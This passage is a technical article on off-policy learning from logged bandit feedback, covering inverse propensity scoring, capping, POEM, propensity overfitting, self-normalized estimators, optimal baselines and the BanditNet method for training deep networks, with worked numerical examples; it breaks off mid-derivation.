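# Thorsten Joachims on self-normalized estimators and BanditNet: learning from logged bandit feedback

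## Background: learning from records of a system's past choices

Learning from logged bandit feedback means improving an automated system by using records of what it did in the past and how people responded. In advertising, the usual example, the system picks an ad for a banner on a web page, and the visitor clicks or doesn't. The log entry holds a description of the user and the page, the ad shown, and the response. It doesn't include how the visitor would have responded to any other ad, and no later processing can recover that information. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm paid and nothing about the others.

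Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released a real log of this kind, with over 103 million ad impressions from the advertising company Criteo. The system filled each banner with one to six products from a pool up to about ten times as large. It gave every candidate product a score, drew the first product at random with probability proportional to the scores, drew the second from those that remained, and so on. Each record contains the features of all the candidates, the chosen products, and any click with its position in the banner. It also contains the probability with which the system drew that banner, which ordinary click logs don't include.

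Such records are cheaper than labeled data. In supervised learning, the standard way to train a classifier, somebody labels each example with the correct answer, which costs money, while a running system produces logs anyway. In *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) hoped to use logs to train deep neural networks on "orders of magnitude more data", including in fields where hand labeling is not viable. All three had worked on systems that interact with users. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called learning from human behavior "a long-running thread throughout my work" in SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*. Swaminathan wrote a doctoral thesis on logged user feedback under Joachims, and Maarten de Rijke, of the University of Amsterdam, studies search engines and recommender systems.

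*Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes a pilot at the financial company Bloomberg. Bloomberg had a classifier that picked the best answer to a query, or no answer if none was good enough. It had learned from a few labeled examples, and more were expensive. It was much easier to log which answer the system gave, the probability of giving that answer, and whether the user responded with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

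### Missing outcomes and over-represented actions

Learning a better system from such a log is difficult for two reasons. The log records outcomes only for the actions the old system took, so a new system can't be scored directly where it would act differently. The old system also chose some actions more often than others, and its choices depended on the circumstances, which distorts even simple comparisons between actions.

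Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate the distortion with a 1986 medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. These are the failures among 700 patients:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A (open surgery) | 6 of 87 | 71 of 263 | 77 of 350 (22%) |
| Treatment B (a less invasive operation) | 36 of 270 | 25 of 80 | 61 of 350 (17%) |

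Treatment B looks better overall, but it failed more often with both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, who were easier to cure. Bottou and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ad data from the search engine Bing. On pages where the top ad had a high predicted click rate, users also clicked more on the second ad (7.5% against 6.2%). When the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the difference reversed in both groups.

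The straightforward solution is a live experiment, or A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new system. Bottou and colleagues point out that each test typically takes a couple of months, requires a complete implementation of the change, and uses up traffic that other tests need. This is tolerable when comparing a few finished candidates, but impractical for a learning algorithm that has to compare thousands of slightly different systems to find a good one.

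### The setting and the IPS estimate

Some notation makes the problem precise. A context x, such as a user and a page, arrives at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. A policy π is a rule that gives each action y a probability π(y | x) in that context, and the system acts by drawing from those probabilities. A policy that always takes the same action in the same context is a special case. The action incurs a loss δ(x, y), which is low when the user is satisfied; a click might count as −1 and no click as 0. The risk of a policy is its expected loss:

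R(π) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) · δ(x, y) ]

The logging policy π0 is the policy that produced the records. The propensity pᵢ = π0(yᵢ | xᵢ) is its probability of choosing the action in record i. A log of n records consists of the entries (xᵢ, yᵢ, pᵢ, δᵢ), and the aim is to find a policy with low risk from these entries alone.

The trouble is that R(π) averages over actions drawn from π, while the log contains actions drawn from π0. Multiplying and dividing by π0(y | x) turns the one average into the other:

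Σ_y π(y | x) · δ(x, y) = Σ_y π0(y | x) · [ π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ] · δ(x, y)

The right-hand side is an expectation under the logging policy, so an average over the log can estimate it. This is inverse propensity scoring, or IPS:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ · π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

The ratio π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ is the importance weight. It is above 1 for actions the new policy would take more often than the old one did, and below 1 for actions it would take less often. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true risk. This is because an action with propensity p appears in a fraction p of the relevant records, and dividing by p exactly corrects for that.

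The kidney stone data illustrate the correction. The context is the size of the stone, and a failed treatment has a loss of 1. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 received treatment A, a propensity of 0.24. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 did, a propensity of 0.77. To estimate the risk of the policy "treatment A for everyone", IPS gives patients who received A a weight of 1/0.24, about 4.10, if their stones were small and 1/0.77, about 1.30, if they were large. Patients who received B get a weight of 0. Treatment A failed for 6 patients with small stones and 71 with large stones, so the estimated risk is (6 × 4.10 + 71 × 1.30) / 700, or 16.7%. The same calculation for "treatment B for everyone" gives 22.1%. IPS thus reverses the misleading ranking from the overall failure rates, without a model of how kidney stones respond to treatment. However, the estimates depend on the accuracy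 of the propensities. Here they are frequencies computed after the fact, and they are right only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. A system that makes its own random draws can store the true propensities.

The argument also requires that every action the new policy might take had some chance of entering the log. If π0 gave an action zero probability, its term drops out of the right-hand side above, and more data cannot restore it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states this minimal condition. Joachims and colleagues use a stronger one, that π0 gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, which also keeps the variance of the estimate bounded. A deterministic logging policy can therefore make learning impossible. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) note in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that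 it is then easy to construct cases in which the learner keeps choosing a worse policy however large the log grows.

IPS is still a standard method, according to Huh and Seo (2026) in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, but some of the largest systems don't meet its requirements. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, report from Meta that in modern ad platforms, auctions, filters and business rules intervene between the ranking model and the ad that appears, so propensities are typically "neither logged nor well-defined". They instead use a model that predicts the response to each ad, which can be biased wherever the new policy differs from the logged data. Joachims and co-authors study a more favorable setting, in which somebody designed the system to randomize its choices and record their probabilities.

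### Variance, capping and the variance penalty

Estimates that are right on average can still be far off individually, and they are when propensities are small. Suppose the logging policy shows a certain ad once in a thousand times, every user who sees it clicks, and the new policy would always show it. If a click counts as −1, the new policy's true risk is −1. A log of 10,000 records will contain the ad about 10 times, give or take 3, and each appearance has a weight of 1,000. The estimate will therefore be around −1, with a standard error of about 0.32. If the logging policy had shown the ad half the time, the standard error would have been 0.01.

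Real logs can be much worse. In the Criteo data, the average inverse propensity for one-product banners is about 12, but the largest is about 536,000. Those banners had roughly 203 million impressions (before the researchers removed some of the unclicked ones) and a click rate of about 0.54%. If a policy were certain to choose that one rare product, a single click on that record would add 0.26 percentage points to the policy's estimated click rate, about half of the logging policy's rate. For six-product banners, the largest inverse propensity is above 10¹⁵. Lefortier and colleagues compared learning methods only on one-product banners.

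The simplest remedy is to cap the weights at some constant M:

R̂ᴹ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ · min{ M, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ }

Capping was in use well before 2015, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* still lists it as a common approach. It lowers variance but adds bias. In the example of the rare ad, M = 100 cuts the standard error from 0.32 to 0.03, but the estimate now centers on −0.1 when the true value is −1, so the learner would reliably miss an excellent ad. If the cap is so low that every weight exceeds it, all policies get the same estimate and the learner cannot choose between them. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M from the spread of the logged propensities, and report that any reasonably large value worked in their experiments, even a fixed value of 100.

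Capping applies the same limit to all policies, but the noise in the estimate differs greatly from policy to policy. When π stays close to π0, the weights stay near 1 and the estimate is steady, but when π concentrates on rarely logged actions, the estimate depends on a handful of records. A learner that searches many policies for the lowest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is noisy, because noisy estimates are more likely to be extreme.

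Swaminathan and Joachims turned this observation into a bound. Write uᵢ for the capped term δᵢ · min{M, π(yᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ} and V̂ar(u) for its sample variance. For losses between −1 and 0 and at least 16 records, it holds with high probability, for all policies in the class at once, that

R(π) ≤ R̂ᴹ(π) + √( 18 · Q · V̂ar(u) / n ) + 15 · M · Q / (n − 1)

where Q grows with the logarithm of the richness of the policy class and with the confidence required. The last term is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on the choice among them. The middle term differs, and the learner can compute its variance from the log. That suggests minimizing the estimate and its uncertainty together:

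minimize over π: R̂ᴹ(π) + γ · √( V̂ar(u) / n )

Swaminathan and Joachims call this principle counterfactual risk minimization because it estimates how a policy would have performed had it been running in place of π0. The added term, γ times the standard error of the estimated risk, is the variance regularization. (The 2015 papers write λ for γ, but λ means something else in BanditNet, the 2018 method for deep networks.) Suppose one policy has an estimated risk of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.005, and another has −0.45 with a standard error of 0.10. Plain IPS selects the second because its estimated risk is lower. With γ = 2 the scores are −0.29 and −0.25, so the first is selected instead. In practice the constants in the bound are too conservative to use directly, so γ is chosen by validation on held-out records.

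### POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims built the principle into an algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2015. Its policies are log-linear:

π_w(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the context and action, w is the list of weights to learn, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The action can be a composite object, such as a set of topic labels for a news article. With q possible labels, there are 2^q possible actions.

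The variance penalty is hard to optimize with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for large-scale training. That method adjusts w after each small batch of records, which works when the objective is a sum with one term per record. The square root of a variance is not such a sum, so POEM replaces it with an upper bound of the form A · Σᵢ uᵢ + B · Σᵢ uᵢ² + C, which is a sum over records and equals the true value at the current w. The algorithm makes a pass through the data with this bound, recomputes A, B and C at the new w, and repeats. This process leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best overall because the objective may have several.

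In the Bloomberg pilot, POEM trained on about 4,000 records and found a policy that improved user feedback by an estimated 30% or more over the existing classifier. The same training without the variance penalty produced a policy that did 3.5% worse than the classifier. Both figures are IPS estimates from a test set of about 500 records, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

Before training, POEM shifts and rescales all losses to lie between −1 and 0, which amounts to assuming that any action missing from the log would have incurred the worst possible loss. In ordinary supervised learning such a shift would make no difference, because adding the same constant to every loss cannot change which policy is best, but it does change which policy POEM selects. Later in 2015, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims traced this sensitivity to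 a fault in the IPS estimate itself, which they named propensity overfitting. They also asked whether capping and a variance penalty are enough to contain it.

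## Mathematical results: why the standard estimate misleads and what self-normalization corrects

### Propensity overfitting

Swaminathan and Joachims use a toy problem to show the fault in the IPS estimate. Contexts and actions are both numbers from 1 to k. An action has a loss of −2 if it equals the context and −1 otherwise. Contexts arrive uniformly at random. The logging policy also chooses actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The best policy always chooses the action equal to the context, and its risk is −2.

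When k = 100, in about 57% of ten-record logs all the contexts differ and the logging policy never chose the right action. Every loss in such a log is −1. Suppose a policy memorizes the log, always taking the logged action in each of the ten contexts. Its importance weight on every record is 1 divided by 1/100, or 100, so its IPS estimate is −100. But no action has a loss below −2, and the memorizer's true risk is between −1.9 and −1, depending on what it does in the other 90 contexts. The best policy has zero weight on every record, so its estimate is 0, and a learner that minimizes the estimate will pick the memorizer instead.

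IPS is still unbiased here. About one log in ten contains a right action, each such record contributes −20 to the best policy's estimate, and the estimate averages −2 over many logs. But unbiasedness holds for a policy fixed before anyone looks at the log, and a learner chooses its policy afterwards.

Making the losses nonnegative doesn't help. Adding 2 to each gives the right action a loss of 0 and the others a loss of 1. The memorizer now scores 100, so the learner will avoid it. However, any policy that takes none of the ten logged actions scores 0, the lowest possible score. About 90% of deterministic policies do this, including some that never take the right action, and IPS gives them the same score as the best policy.

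Write S for a policy's average importance weight over the log. Adding a constant c to every loss changes the true risk by c, but it changes the IPS estimate by c · S. The memorizer has S = 100 and the best policy has S = 0, so the choice of constant decides which of them looks better:

| Added to every loss | IPS estimate, memorizer | IPS estimate, best policy | True risk, best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
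| 0 | −100 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the error comes entirely from the weights, because all ten losses are identical and contain no pattern to fit. This is called propensity overfitting. With negative losses the learner favors the logged actions, and with positive losses it avoids them. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a flexible model fits accidental patterns in the losses, and its training error comes out too low, but never below the smallest possible loss. More data reduces propensity overfitting slowly. If n records cover l distinct contexts, some policy has an estimate of −k · l / n or lower. With 1,000 records, which will almost certainly cover all 100 contexts, that bound is still −10.

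Capping and the variance penalty, the two remedies in POEM, both fail here. A cap of M changes the memorizer's estimate from −100 to −M, a value the true risk could take only if M is 2 or less. After the shift to positive losses, a cap does nothing because the policies with the lowest estimates already have weights of 0. The variance penalty is zero both for the memorizer, because all ten terms in its estimate are equal, and for the policies that avoid the logged actions. Real logs are less extreme, and Swaminathan and Joachims say the penalty helps against both kinds of overfitting, but that propensity overfitting also distorts the variance estimate, especially when losses are positive.

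### The average weight and the self-normalized estimate

What makes S useful is that its expected value is known. If the logging policy gives some probability to every action that π might take, then

E[S] = E_x [ Σ_y π0(y | x) · π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ] = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) ] = 1

The average importance weight, S, has an expected value of 1 because the propensities cancel and the probabilities of any policy sum to 1. The IPS estimate uses the same weights, so when S is far from 1, the estimate is probably far off too.

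In the toy problem, a deterministic policy fixed in advance would have an expected S of 1, with a standard error of about 3 over ten records, so the memorizer's S of 100 is too high to be chance. A low S is weaker evidence of a problem in a log this small, since even the best policy has S = 0 about 90% of the time. Another common diagnostic, the effective sample size, does not detect the memorizer. It is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ is the importance weight of record i, and it measures how evenly the weights are spread. The memorizer's weights are all equal, so its effective sample size is 10, the maximum for ten records.

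One could use S to throw out suspicious policies. Swaminathan and Joachims instead build the correction into the estimate by dividing by S:

R̂_SNIPS(π) = Σᵢ δᵢ · wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = R̂(π) / S

This is the self-normalized estimator, or SNIPS. S is a control variate, a quantity with a known expectation that is correlated with the estimate and so can cancel some of its error.

The formula is much older than its use in learning. Survey statisticians know IPS as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from 1952, and the self-normalized version as the Hájek estimator. In 1954, Hale Trotter and John Tukey considered a family of estimators containing both, for computer simulations. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) uses a simple case to show why self-normalization helps. Ten people would all answer 1 to a question. Nine each have a 50% chance of being sampled, and the tenth has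 a chance of one in 100,000. If four of the nine are sampled, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average is 0.8. If the tenth person is sampled as well, it jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is exactly 1 either way, because the same weights appear in both its numerator and its denominator.

The fractions wᵢ / Σ wᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so SNIPS is a weighted average of the observed losses and always lies within their range. Adding c to every loss adds exactly c to the estimate, which is the equivariance that IPS lacks. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, show the same thing through the gradient, the direction in which a learner adjusts its policy. The gradient of SNIPS depends only on differences between the outcomes of pairs of records, so adding a constant to every outcome leaves it unchanged. SNIPS is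 also consistent, because as the log grows, the numerator of R̂ / S approaches the true risk and the denominator approaches 1.

Self-normalization introduces some bias in finite samples. With a single record, SNIPS returns the loss of that record whatever its weight, so on average it gives the risk of the logging policy. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. In *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) prove an upper bound on the bias of D · (6σ² + 2σ) / n, where D is the range of the losses and σ² is the variance of the weights. For a deterministic policy evaluated on uniform logs with 100 actions and losses between 0 and 1, the bound drops below 0.01 at about 61,000 records, though the actual bias may be much smaller.

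The self-normalized estimate stays in a fixed range, so its error is also easier to bound than that of IPS when some weights are very large. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound on a policy's expected reward that holds with a chosen probability at any sample size, and uses it to pick the best of a finite set of policies. The bound requires a known logging policy and a problem in which exactly one action per context earns a reward.

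In the toy problem, SNIPS gives the memorizer −1, its true average loss in the ten logged contexts. For the best policy, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. Every policy with a defined estimate gets −1, which is fair because ten identical losses are no evidence for preferring one policy to another. Log-linear policies and neural networks with a softmax output give every action some probability, so they never produce 0/0. But they can still give the logged actions so little probability that the estimate depends on a few records.

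### Variance and the optimal baseline

SNIPS often has much lower variance than IPS, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, suppose there is one context and the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Actions 1 and 2 have rewards of 1 and 0, or losses of 0 and 1. The new policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9, so its weights are 1.8 and 0.2 and its true risk is 0.1.

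IPS on the rewards averages terms that are either 1.8 or 0, with a variance of 0.81 per record. IPS on the losses averages terms that are either 0 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.01. SNIPS gives the same estimate for both once losses are converted to rewards, and for large logs its variance is 0.0324 per record. Self-normalization cuts the variance by a factor of 25 compared with IPS on the rewards, but more than triples it compared with IPS on the losses.

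A baseline explains these numbers. Subtract a constant β from every loss, apply IPS, and add β back:

R̂_β(π) = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (δᵢ − β)

This estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, because the weights have expectation 1. IPS on losses has β = 0, and IPS on rewards is equivalent to β = 1. Gupta and colleagues derived the β that minimizes the variance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) then formally compared the resulting estimator with SNIPS in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*. They work with rewards r, for which the best baseline is β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w). The same argument holds for losses, with δ in place of r.

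Their proof starts from an exact identity. The difference between SNIPS and the estimate with β = R(π), the policy's own true risk, is

R̂_SNIPS − R̂_β=R(π) = (R̂ − R(π) · S) · (1 − S) / S

Both R̂ − R(π) · S and 1 − S shrink like 1/√n, so the difference shrinks like 1/n, faster than the error of either estimate. In large logs, SNIPS therefore behaves like a baseline estimate with β fixed at the policy's own risk. That is one choice of baseline among many, and β* is by definition at least as good. The theorem says that the mean squared error with β* is no larger than that of SNIPS, up to a term of order 1/n², and strictly smaller for large enough n unless β* happens to equal R(π) or the weights don't vary. The gap in variance is

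Var(w) · (R(π) − β*)² / n

In the example with two actions, Var(w) is 0.64 and β* is −0.125:

| Estimate | Baseline on the losses | Variance per record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPS on rewards | 1 | 0.81 |
| SNIPS (large logs) | 0.1 | 0.0324 |
| IPS on losses | 0 | 0.01 |
| Optimal baseline | −0.125 | 0 |

With β* every record contributes the same amount, 0.225, so the estimate is exact after a single record. Larger problems won't work out so exactly, but there too the best baseline can lie outside the range of the losses, while the baseline SNIPS uses is always within it.

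Khan and Ugander had already proved a corresponding result for survey sampling. With the best correction, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of the Horvitz–Thompson or Hájek estimators. The Hájek estimator matches this variance only when outcomes are uncorrelated with a quantity that depends on the sampling probabilities. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, also optimizes the control variate, which the earlier work fixed as the average weight.

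The theorem assumes independent records, bounded rewards, bounded weights and a logging policy that covers the new one. When the largest possible weight, W, is high, a "large enough" log can be very large. One step of the proof bounds the chance that S falls below 1/2 by exp(−n / 2W²). With W = 1,000, this bound is not very informative until the log has several million records, although the bound is loose. In practice β* also has to be estimated. Estimating it from the same log introduces a bias of order 1/n, the same order as SNIPS's, and estimating it on a separate part of the log avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta concede that SNIPS "remains a stable and convenient default in very small-sample regimes", and that the difference can be negligible when the new policy is close to the logging policy.

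### The case for self-normalization in ranking

London and colleagues, a group at Amazon Music that includes Joachims, argue for self-normalization on practical grounds. Capping needs a threshold, and doubly robust estimation, another popular method, needs a model that predicts outcomes. Self-normalization needs neither, which matters to people who can't or don't want to tune an estimator.

They apply it to rankings, where treating a whole list as one action would make the weights very large. They assume that a click at some position depends only on the context and the item shown there. Each position then has its own importance weights, and their estimator SNIPM computes a separate SNIPS estimate for each position and adds them up. A variant, SNIPM-G, divides the total by one average weight over all positions. The bias of both shrinks at the rate k/n, where k is now the number of positions.

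On synthetic data with 10,000 or more records, SNIPM had the lowest error of any method except one that was given the true probability of users looking at each position. Capped estimates stopped improving as the log grew, because their bias remained. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that self-normalizing an IPS-type estimate for rankings of 14 items raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut the variance from 314 to 6.5.

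These comparisons show that self-normalization beats plain weighting and capping in difficult ranking problems, but they don't include the optimal baseline. Like self-normalization, Jeunen and Gupta's baseline needs no tuning, because a closed formula gives it from two moments estimated from the log. Jeunen and Gupta extend it to rankings and prove that it does at least as well as SNIPM at each position in large logs. The guarantee doesn't cover the total over positions, because their version ignores the dependence between positions. For evaluating a given policy on a reasonably large log, the optimal baseline now has the better theoretical case, but SNIPS is simpler.

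### Overfitting across contexts

A learner can also exploit the log while keeping S at 1. Suppose two contexts are equally common. Every action has a loss of 0 in context A and a loss of 1 in context B, so every policy has a risk of 0.5. The logging policy chooses uniformly between two actions, and the log contains each context once, both times with action 1. A policy that plays action 1 in A and action 2 in B has weights of 2 and 0, so S = 1, and the IPS and SNIPS estimates of its risk are both 0.

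The policy avoids the record from the high-loss context, and the estimate counts the low-loss context twice. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) explain in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* that a policy may redistribute weight among the actions within a context but cannot control which contexts arrive. The weights should therefore average 1 within each context, but S measures only the average across all contexts. A policy that plays action 1 in both contexts has S = 2, which looks worse, yet its SNIPS estimate is exactly 0.5.

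This can lead to harmful choices as well as wrong estimates. Liu and colleagues describe a problem where the best possible reward in half the contexts is −1 and the worst is −5. If a logged action earned −1, a learner can raise its estimated reward by switching to an action that was never logged in that context, which may well earn −5. In medicine, such a learner would depart from the recorded treatment of the sickest patients because their outcomes were poor, even where that treatment was the best available.

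The usual safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Making all rewards positive removes the incentive to avoid bad contexts under plain IPS, but not under SNIPS, because SNIPS is equivariant. A validation set scored with the same kind of estimate may not catch the problem, since a policy that avoids the logged actions in bad contexts can gain the same false advantage there. If the policy avoids only a few contexts, the variance and the effective sample size hardly change.

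Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy to eligible actions, meaning actions the log contains for the same context or a sufficiently similar one. In the example with A and B, only action 1 is eligible in either context, so the false estimate of 0 disappears. They tested the restriction in a simulator of tumor growth with 30 monthly treatment decisions, on a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by live learning scores 100. A learner with a self-normalized objective and a variance penalty averaged 77 over five runs (standard error 15), and its estimates were about 16 points too high. With the restriction, the average was 96 (standard error 2) and there was no overestimate. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions than for single choices, so these figures don't show how serious it would be with a typical ad or search log. The restriction also depends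 on a sensible measure of similarity. If every context is unique and none count as similar, the policy can only repeat the logged actions.

Self-normalization also fails when the new policy can choose actions outside the range of logged actions. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, encountered this when choosing numerical settings for a video recommender. If the logging policy draws settings uniformly from a fixed interval and the new policy follows a bell curve that extends beyond it, the expected value of S is below 1. Dividing by S then gives the average outcome over only the settings inside the interval, so a learner can improve its score by moving the policy towards the edge or past it. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing the logged settings from a bell curve too, so that no setting has zero probability.

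## Mathematical results: how BanditNet makes the estimator usable for deep networks

Self-normalization corrects the IPS estimate but turns a sum over records into a ratio of two sums, and the usual way of training deep networks works only for sums. BanditNet, which Joachims and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the ratio by training the same network several times on ordinary IPS, subtracting a different constant from the losses each time.

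### Networks as policies, and the trouble with ratios

A neural network for classification computes a score f(x, y) for every action y that is possible in context x. Its last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

π_θ(y | x) = exp(f_θ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f_θ(x, y′))

Here θ is the network's parameters, which training adjusts. POEM's log-linear policies have the same form, with w · φ(x, y) as the score. In supervised learning, people usually read the probabilities as the network's confidence in each label. BanditNet treats them as a policy and draws an action from them. Any architecture with a softmax output therefore works, and only the training objective has to change. The standard objective, cross-entropy, needs the correct label for every example, but a bandit log reveals that label only when the logging policy chose it.

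Computing an exact gradient would require a pass through the whole log at each of many thousands of training steps, so deep networks rely on stochastic gradient descent, as POEM does. IPS suits this method because it has one term per record, and the gradient of a randomly chosen term equals the full gradient on average.

SNIPS lacks this property. On a batch of one record, the SNIPS estimate equals that record's loss regardless of the policy, so its gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. Larger batches give a nonzero gradient, but it is still biased.

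Joachims and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula can fix this. Suppose some function h of a single record were an unbiased gradient, so that its average over any log equaled the SNIPS gradient for that log. Take two logs that share n records and differ only in the last one, z′ in one log and z″ in the other. Subtracting the two equations gives

(n + 1) · [ ∇R̂_SNIPS(log with z′) − ∇R̂_SNIPS(log with z″) ] = h(z′) − h(z″)

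The right-hand side depends only on z′ and z″, but the left-hand side also depends on the n shared records, because every record enters the denominator of SNIPS. The two sides therefore can't always be equal, so h doesn't exist.

### Replacing the ratio with a constant

Let S* be the average importance weight of the policy with the lowest SNIPS estimate. Among policies with that same average weight, dividing by S* doesn't change the ranking, so this policy also has the lowest IPS estimate:

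minimize over θ: R̂(π_θ), subject to S(π_θ) = S*

Nobody knows S* in advance, but it is a single number and probably close to 1. One could try several values S₁, …, S_k, solve the problem for each, and keep the solution with the lowest ratio. But the constraint involves the whole log, so it is awkward to enforce with small batches. The standard technique for constraints is to add a multiplier λ:

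L(θ, λ) = R̂(π_θ) − λ · (S(π_θ) − Sⱼ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ − λ) · π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ + λ · Sⱼ

Meeting the constraint for a particular Sⱼ would require minimizing over θ while maximizing over λ. BanditNet only needs to explore a range of Sⱼ values, so it can fix λ, minimize over θ, and compute S afterwards. With λ fixed, the last term is a constant and can be dropped. This leaves the IPS estimate with δ − λ in place of δ, which has one term per record.

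The whole algorithm is:

1. Choose a grid of values for λ.
2. For each λ, train the network by stochastic gradient descent on IPS with losses δᵢ − λ.
3. Go through the log once with each trained network and compute S and the SNIPS estimate, using the original losses.
4. Keep the network with the lowest SNIPS estimate, after discarding any whose S is suspiciously far from 1.

BanditNet requires a separate training run for each value of λ. The 2018 experiments used nine values between 0.65 and 1.05, so obtaining one network took nine complete runs. The grid of λ values also has to suit the scale of the losses. If losses of 0 and 1 were recoded as −1 and 0, the equivalent grid would run from −0.35 to 0.05, and the old grid would give different networks. Unlike SNIPS, BanditNet is equivariant only if the grid shifts with the losses.

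Joachims and colleagues also let users add POEM's variance penalty, computed on the translated losses. The same upper bound makes the penalty suitable for small batches. The penalty adds a second constant to tune, γ, and they left it out of their experiments because the dataset had no separate validation set.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The search over λ would be haphazard if S responded to it erratically. Theorem 1 rules this out: a larger λ gives a larger S. Write f for a policy's IPS estimate and g for its S, so that training with λ minimizes f − λg. Let λ_a < λ_b, with minimizers a and b that are not equally good under both objectives. Each is the best for its own λ, so

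f_a − λ_a · g_a < f_b − λ_a · g_b

f_b − λ_b · g_b < f_a − λ_b · g_a

Adding the two lines cancels f and leaves (λ_b − λ_a) · g_b > (λ_b − λ_a) · g_a, so g_b > g_a. If S comes out too low, the next run should therefore use a larger λ. The proof assumes that training finds the true minimum each time, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

Theorem 2 concerns how far from 1 the search has to go. If every propensity is at least p, the policy with the lowest true risk has an S between 1 − ε and 1 + ε with probability at least

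1 − 2 · exp(−2nε²p²)

With 50,000 records and a smallest propensity of 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 0.9999 for ε = 0.1, so a search limited to S between 0.9 and 1.1 would almost certainly include the best policy. For ε = 0.05 the guarantee falls to 0.84. Joachims and colleagues used a margin of 0.026 in practice, for which the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Their test relies on the normal approximation rather than the theorem. They estimated the standard error of S from the log, found it below 0.013 for every trained network, and recommended discarding networks whose S was more than two standard errors from 1.

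The bound deteriorates quickly when propensities are small, because p is squared. With a smallest propensity of 0.01, the 0.9999 guarantee at ε = 0.1 requires 5 million records. The bound also covers only a policy fixed in advance, not one that a learner picks after seeing the log. The theorem gives a range for S but not for λ, so the grid for λ must still be chosen by trial and error.

### What λ does during training

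Each record pushes the probability of its logged action up or down with a force of (δ − λ)/p. For losses of 0 (correct) and 1 (wrong), a negative factor raises the action's probability and a positive one lowers it:

| λ | Factor, correct logged action | Factor, wrong logged action | Effect on the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +1/p | only avoids wrong actions |
| 0.1 | −0.1/p | +0.9/p | mostly avoids wrong actions |
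| 0.9 | −0.9/p | +0.1/p | mostly imitates correct actions |
| 1 | −1/p | 0 | only imitates correct actions |
| 1.05 | −1.05/p | −0.05/p | imitates all logged actions, even wrong ones |

With λ = 0, which is plain IPS, the network learns nothing from correct actions. This wastes a lot of information when there are ten classes, because a correct action identifies the class, while a wrong one leaves nine possibilities. As in the toy problem with nonnegative losses, the network can reach the lowest possible score just by avoiding logged actions. In the 2018 experiments, the network trained this way performed worse than the logging policy.

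Which λ would minimize SNIPS exactly? The 2018 paper doesn't say, but the answer follows from the gradient of the ratio:

∇(R̂ / S) = (∇R̂ − R̂_SNIPS · ∇S) / S

The gradient of R̂_SNIPS is zero when ∇R̂ = R̂_SNIPS · ∇S. Training with a fixed λ stops where ∇R̂ = λ · ∇S. The two conditions match when λ equals the policy's own SNIPS risk. This deduction is consistent with Jeunen and Gupta's theorem that, in large logs, SNIPS behaves like a baseline set at the policy's own risk.

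The experiments favored much larger values. The best networks had error rates of 8% to 13%, but λ worked well between 0.8 and 1.0, and Joachims and colleagues found that setting it to the estimated risk was far from optimal. Rewriting the training objective suggests why:

R̂ − λ · S = S · (R̂_SNIPS − λ)

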